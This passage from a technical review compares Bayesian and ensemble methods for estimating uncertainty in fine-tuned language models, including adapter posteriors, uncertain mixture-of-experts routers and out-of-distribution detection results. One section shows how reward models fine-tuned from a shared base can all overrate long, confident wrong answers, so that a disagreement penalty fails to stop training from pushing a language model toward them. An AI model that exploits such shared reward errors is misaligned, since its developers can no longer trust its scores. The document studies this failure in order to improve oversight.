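This is the best result for disagreement in a language model among these studies. A plausible reason it beats entropy in this task is that many words can end an English sentence, so a model that understands the sentence perfectly may still have high entropy. Mutual information subtracts that part of the entropy. However, the test has only 100 statements in each language, so an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.02, and the gap between the last two rows is less certain than the gap between one model and ten. The test is also easy, since a simple program that recognises languages would separate Samoan from English almost perfectly.

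Duffield and colleagues also drew successive samples from a single run. This did not improve the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and they suspect that the run stayed near one solution. Their sampler differs from ordinary training by added noise, and they point out that this noise becomes very small when the dataset is large. The benefit may therefore have come mainly from training ten times separately. An ordinary ensemble of ten fine-tuned models might have done as well, but the comparison did not include one.

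Dubovik and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model. They fine-tuned it to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then gave it two kinds of unfamiliar text: sentence pairs from a paraphrase task and sentences from film reviews. They compared an ordinary adapter and their small matrix $R$, each with and without a SWAG posterior.

| Trained weights | Score | AUROC, paraphrases | AUROC, film reviews |
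|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | Entropy | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Adapter with posterior | Entropy | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Adapter with posterior | Mutual information | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Small matrix | Entropy | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Small matrix with posterior | Entropy | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Small matrix with posterior | Mutual information | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Adding a posterior raised the AUROC of entropy in only one of the four comparisons. Mutual information did worse than entropy in every case. Dubovik and colleagues attribute the detection to both Bayesian learning and the restriction to a small subspace, but their numbers support the role of the subspace much better than that of Bayesian learning.

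The adapter with a posterior is the clearest example of how a wider distribution can be misleading. Its average entropy was 0.36 on the paraphrases and 0.43 on the film reviews, compared with 0.02 and 0.05 for the ordinary adapter. But its AUROC was below 0.5, which means it tended to be even less certain about the familiar sentences. Its higher entropy on unfamiliar text therefore doesn't show that the posterior cured the model's overconfidence.

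The two experiments differ in model, task and kind of unfamiliar text, so the contrast cannot be attributed to a single cause. SWAG samples around one solution, as did the single run that failed on Llama 3, whereas the successful Llama 3 samples came from separate runs. This difference fits the earlier evidence from image classifiers.

Disagreement may be more useful for choosing which examples to label. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten labelled questions, each asking which equation matches a plotted curve, and repeatedly added the ten that scored highest. Except for Laplace, the Bayesian methods, which scored questions by mutual information, reached a better log-likelihood than the single models, which scored them by entropy. But a Bayesian average also tends to give better probabilities than a single adapter trained on the same few examples, as on Winogrande, so it is unclear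 how much of the improvement came from using disagreement to choose the questions.

### Uncertain routers

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them to process each token. The router compares the token's internal representation with one learned vector per expert, turns the results into probabilities and selects the experts with the highest probabilities. The router's weights are a small share of the model, but a wrong selection in an early layer affects all later layers.

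In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, Li (2025) put distributions on the routers of Granite 3.1, a model with 3 billion weights. Some versions sampled the router's weights by dropout, SWAG or an ensemble of ten routers. Others trained an extra network that took in the token and output a mean and a variance for each expert's score. Li fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and treated other school science questions as a small shift and questions on medicine and law as a large one. Li reported more stable routing, better calibration and better OOD detection than with the ordinary router. Another version learned how much randomness to use for each token, but this randomness often collapsed during training, making it a less reliable signal for detection.

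In the versions with an extra network, that trained network outputs the variance, so these versions are not posteriors over weights in the sense used so far. The variance can depend directly on the input, but the network is not guaranteed to output a large variance for a token unlike those it was trained on.

These versions also average the sampled probabilities before they pick the experts. Suppose a layer uses one of two experts, and two samples give the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). The average is (0.55, 0.45), so the model always uses the first expert and produces one answer. The samples favor different experts, but comparing answers can't reveal this because there is only one. Kirsch described the same loss of information about disagreement when averaging within an ensemble. A monitor would have to measure the disagreement at the router, and Li tests such router-level scores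 as well as the usual ones.

### Errors that every sample shares

All these posteriors leave out uncertainty about the frozen weights. If $W_0$ were uncertain too, the variance of an output would split into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{W_0}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x) \mid W_0)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{W_0}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid W_0]\big).$$

An adapter posterior estimates only the first part, and only for the one $W_0$ that the developers trained. Suppose two sets of pretrained weights were equally plausible, and after fine-tuning they gave the same answer average scores of 3 and $-1$, each with an adapter variance of 0.2. The total variance would be 4.2. Someone with only one of the models would measure 0.2 and miss about 95% of the total variance.

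Detection is still possible when some weights are frozen. The frozen weights act as the features $\phi(x)$ do in the linear model, and the samples can disagree strongly about an input if its features point in a direction that the fine-tuning data did not constrain. But if the pretrained model represents an unfamiliar input just like a familiar one, no distribution over the adapter can separate the two. The samples also share any error in $W_0$ that fine-tuning did not change, so they will all give the same wrong answer.

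The problem is most serious for reward models. A reward model scores answers by how much people would prefer them, and developers train a language model to produce answers that score highly. They usually build the reward model by fine-tuning a pretrained language model, so an ensemble that takes little compute consists of several reward models fine-tuned from the same base. A natural safeguard is to take the ensemble's average score and subtract a penalty for disagreement among its members. This is a practical form of the distribution over reward functions that *The role of Bayesian ML in AI safety* considered.

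Suppose five such reward models score a long, confident and wrong answer at 7.9, 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1, because the base they share associates length with quality. They score a short, correct answer at 6.0, 6.5, 7.0, 7.5 and 8.0. The wrong answer leads by 1.0 on average, and the safeguard of subtracting one standard deviation from each average increases its lead to 1.6. Training on the penalised scores would then push the language model towards answers that the reward models all overrate by similar amounts, because those answers score highest.

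The penalty can still help with errors that arise by chance during fine-tuning, because these differ from one reward model to the next. The reward models would need separately pretrained bases to expose errors from pretraining, which means repeating the part of training that takes the most compute. Even separate pretraining might not expose these errors if all the bases learned the same association from similar text.

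### What counts as unfamiliar

Whether an input is OOD depends on the distribution of the training inputs. A fine-tuned language model has two such distributions, one for pretraining and one for fine-tuning, and developers often do not disclose the first. MMLU's biology questions are OOD relative to OpenBookQA, but the 14-billion-weight model answered 88% of them correctly after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA alone, evidently because it had the relevant knowledge from pretraining. Samoan was absent from Duffield and colleagues' textbooks, but Llama 3's pretraining text may well have included some.

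An adapter posterior responds to how unfamiliar a question is relative to the fine-tuning data. High disagreement among its samples on a biology question would correctly indicate that the fine-tuning data contain little relevant information, but a monitor that rejected the question would usually discard a right answer. Conversely, if a question closely resembles the fine-tuning data but depends on a fact that the model learned incorrectly in pretraining, the samples may agree on the wrong answer.

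Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by generating their own data. Samplawski and colleagues used a program to produce plots and equations, partly because questions about them are unlikely to overlap with typical pretraining text. They recommend tasks on which fine-tuning clearly improves the model, since the adapter then holds knowledge that the base model lacked. This makes it clearer what the posterior's uncertainty is about, though it does not establish what was in the base model's training data.

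### Measuring uncertainty from the outputs alone

A user can also measure uncertainty from one model's output alone, using either the entropy of its next token or how often its answers differ when it is asked the same question several times. Computing the entropy takes a single pass through the model. The sampling-based methods in Samplawski and colleagues' comparison needed ten passes per question, and none was much faster than the others. On RoBERTa-large, the entropy of the single small-matrix model detected film reviews better than the average over its posterior did, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.74. But on Llama 3, averaging over the posterior raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.95.

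Sampling several answers from one model takes about as much compute as sampling one answer from each of the same number of posterior samples, but with the weights fixed, the answers vary only because of the model's own output probabilities. If the model gives the first answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.9, ten repetitions will include about one different answer, which gives only a rough estimate of a probability the model had already computed. Repetition can be more informative when each answer follows a long chain of reasoning, because the probabilities of individual tokens do not show how often the chains reach the same answer.

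Samplawski and colleagues describe output-based methods as often effective but unable to probe uncertainty in the weights, and leave them out of their comparison. A fair test would give output-based and weight-posterior methods the same number of passes and the same open-ended questions. Both would still miss a wrong answer to which the pretrained model assigns very high probability, since ten adapters on that model can repeat it as consistently as one model sampled ten times.
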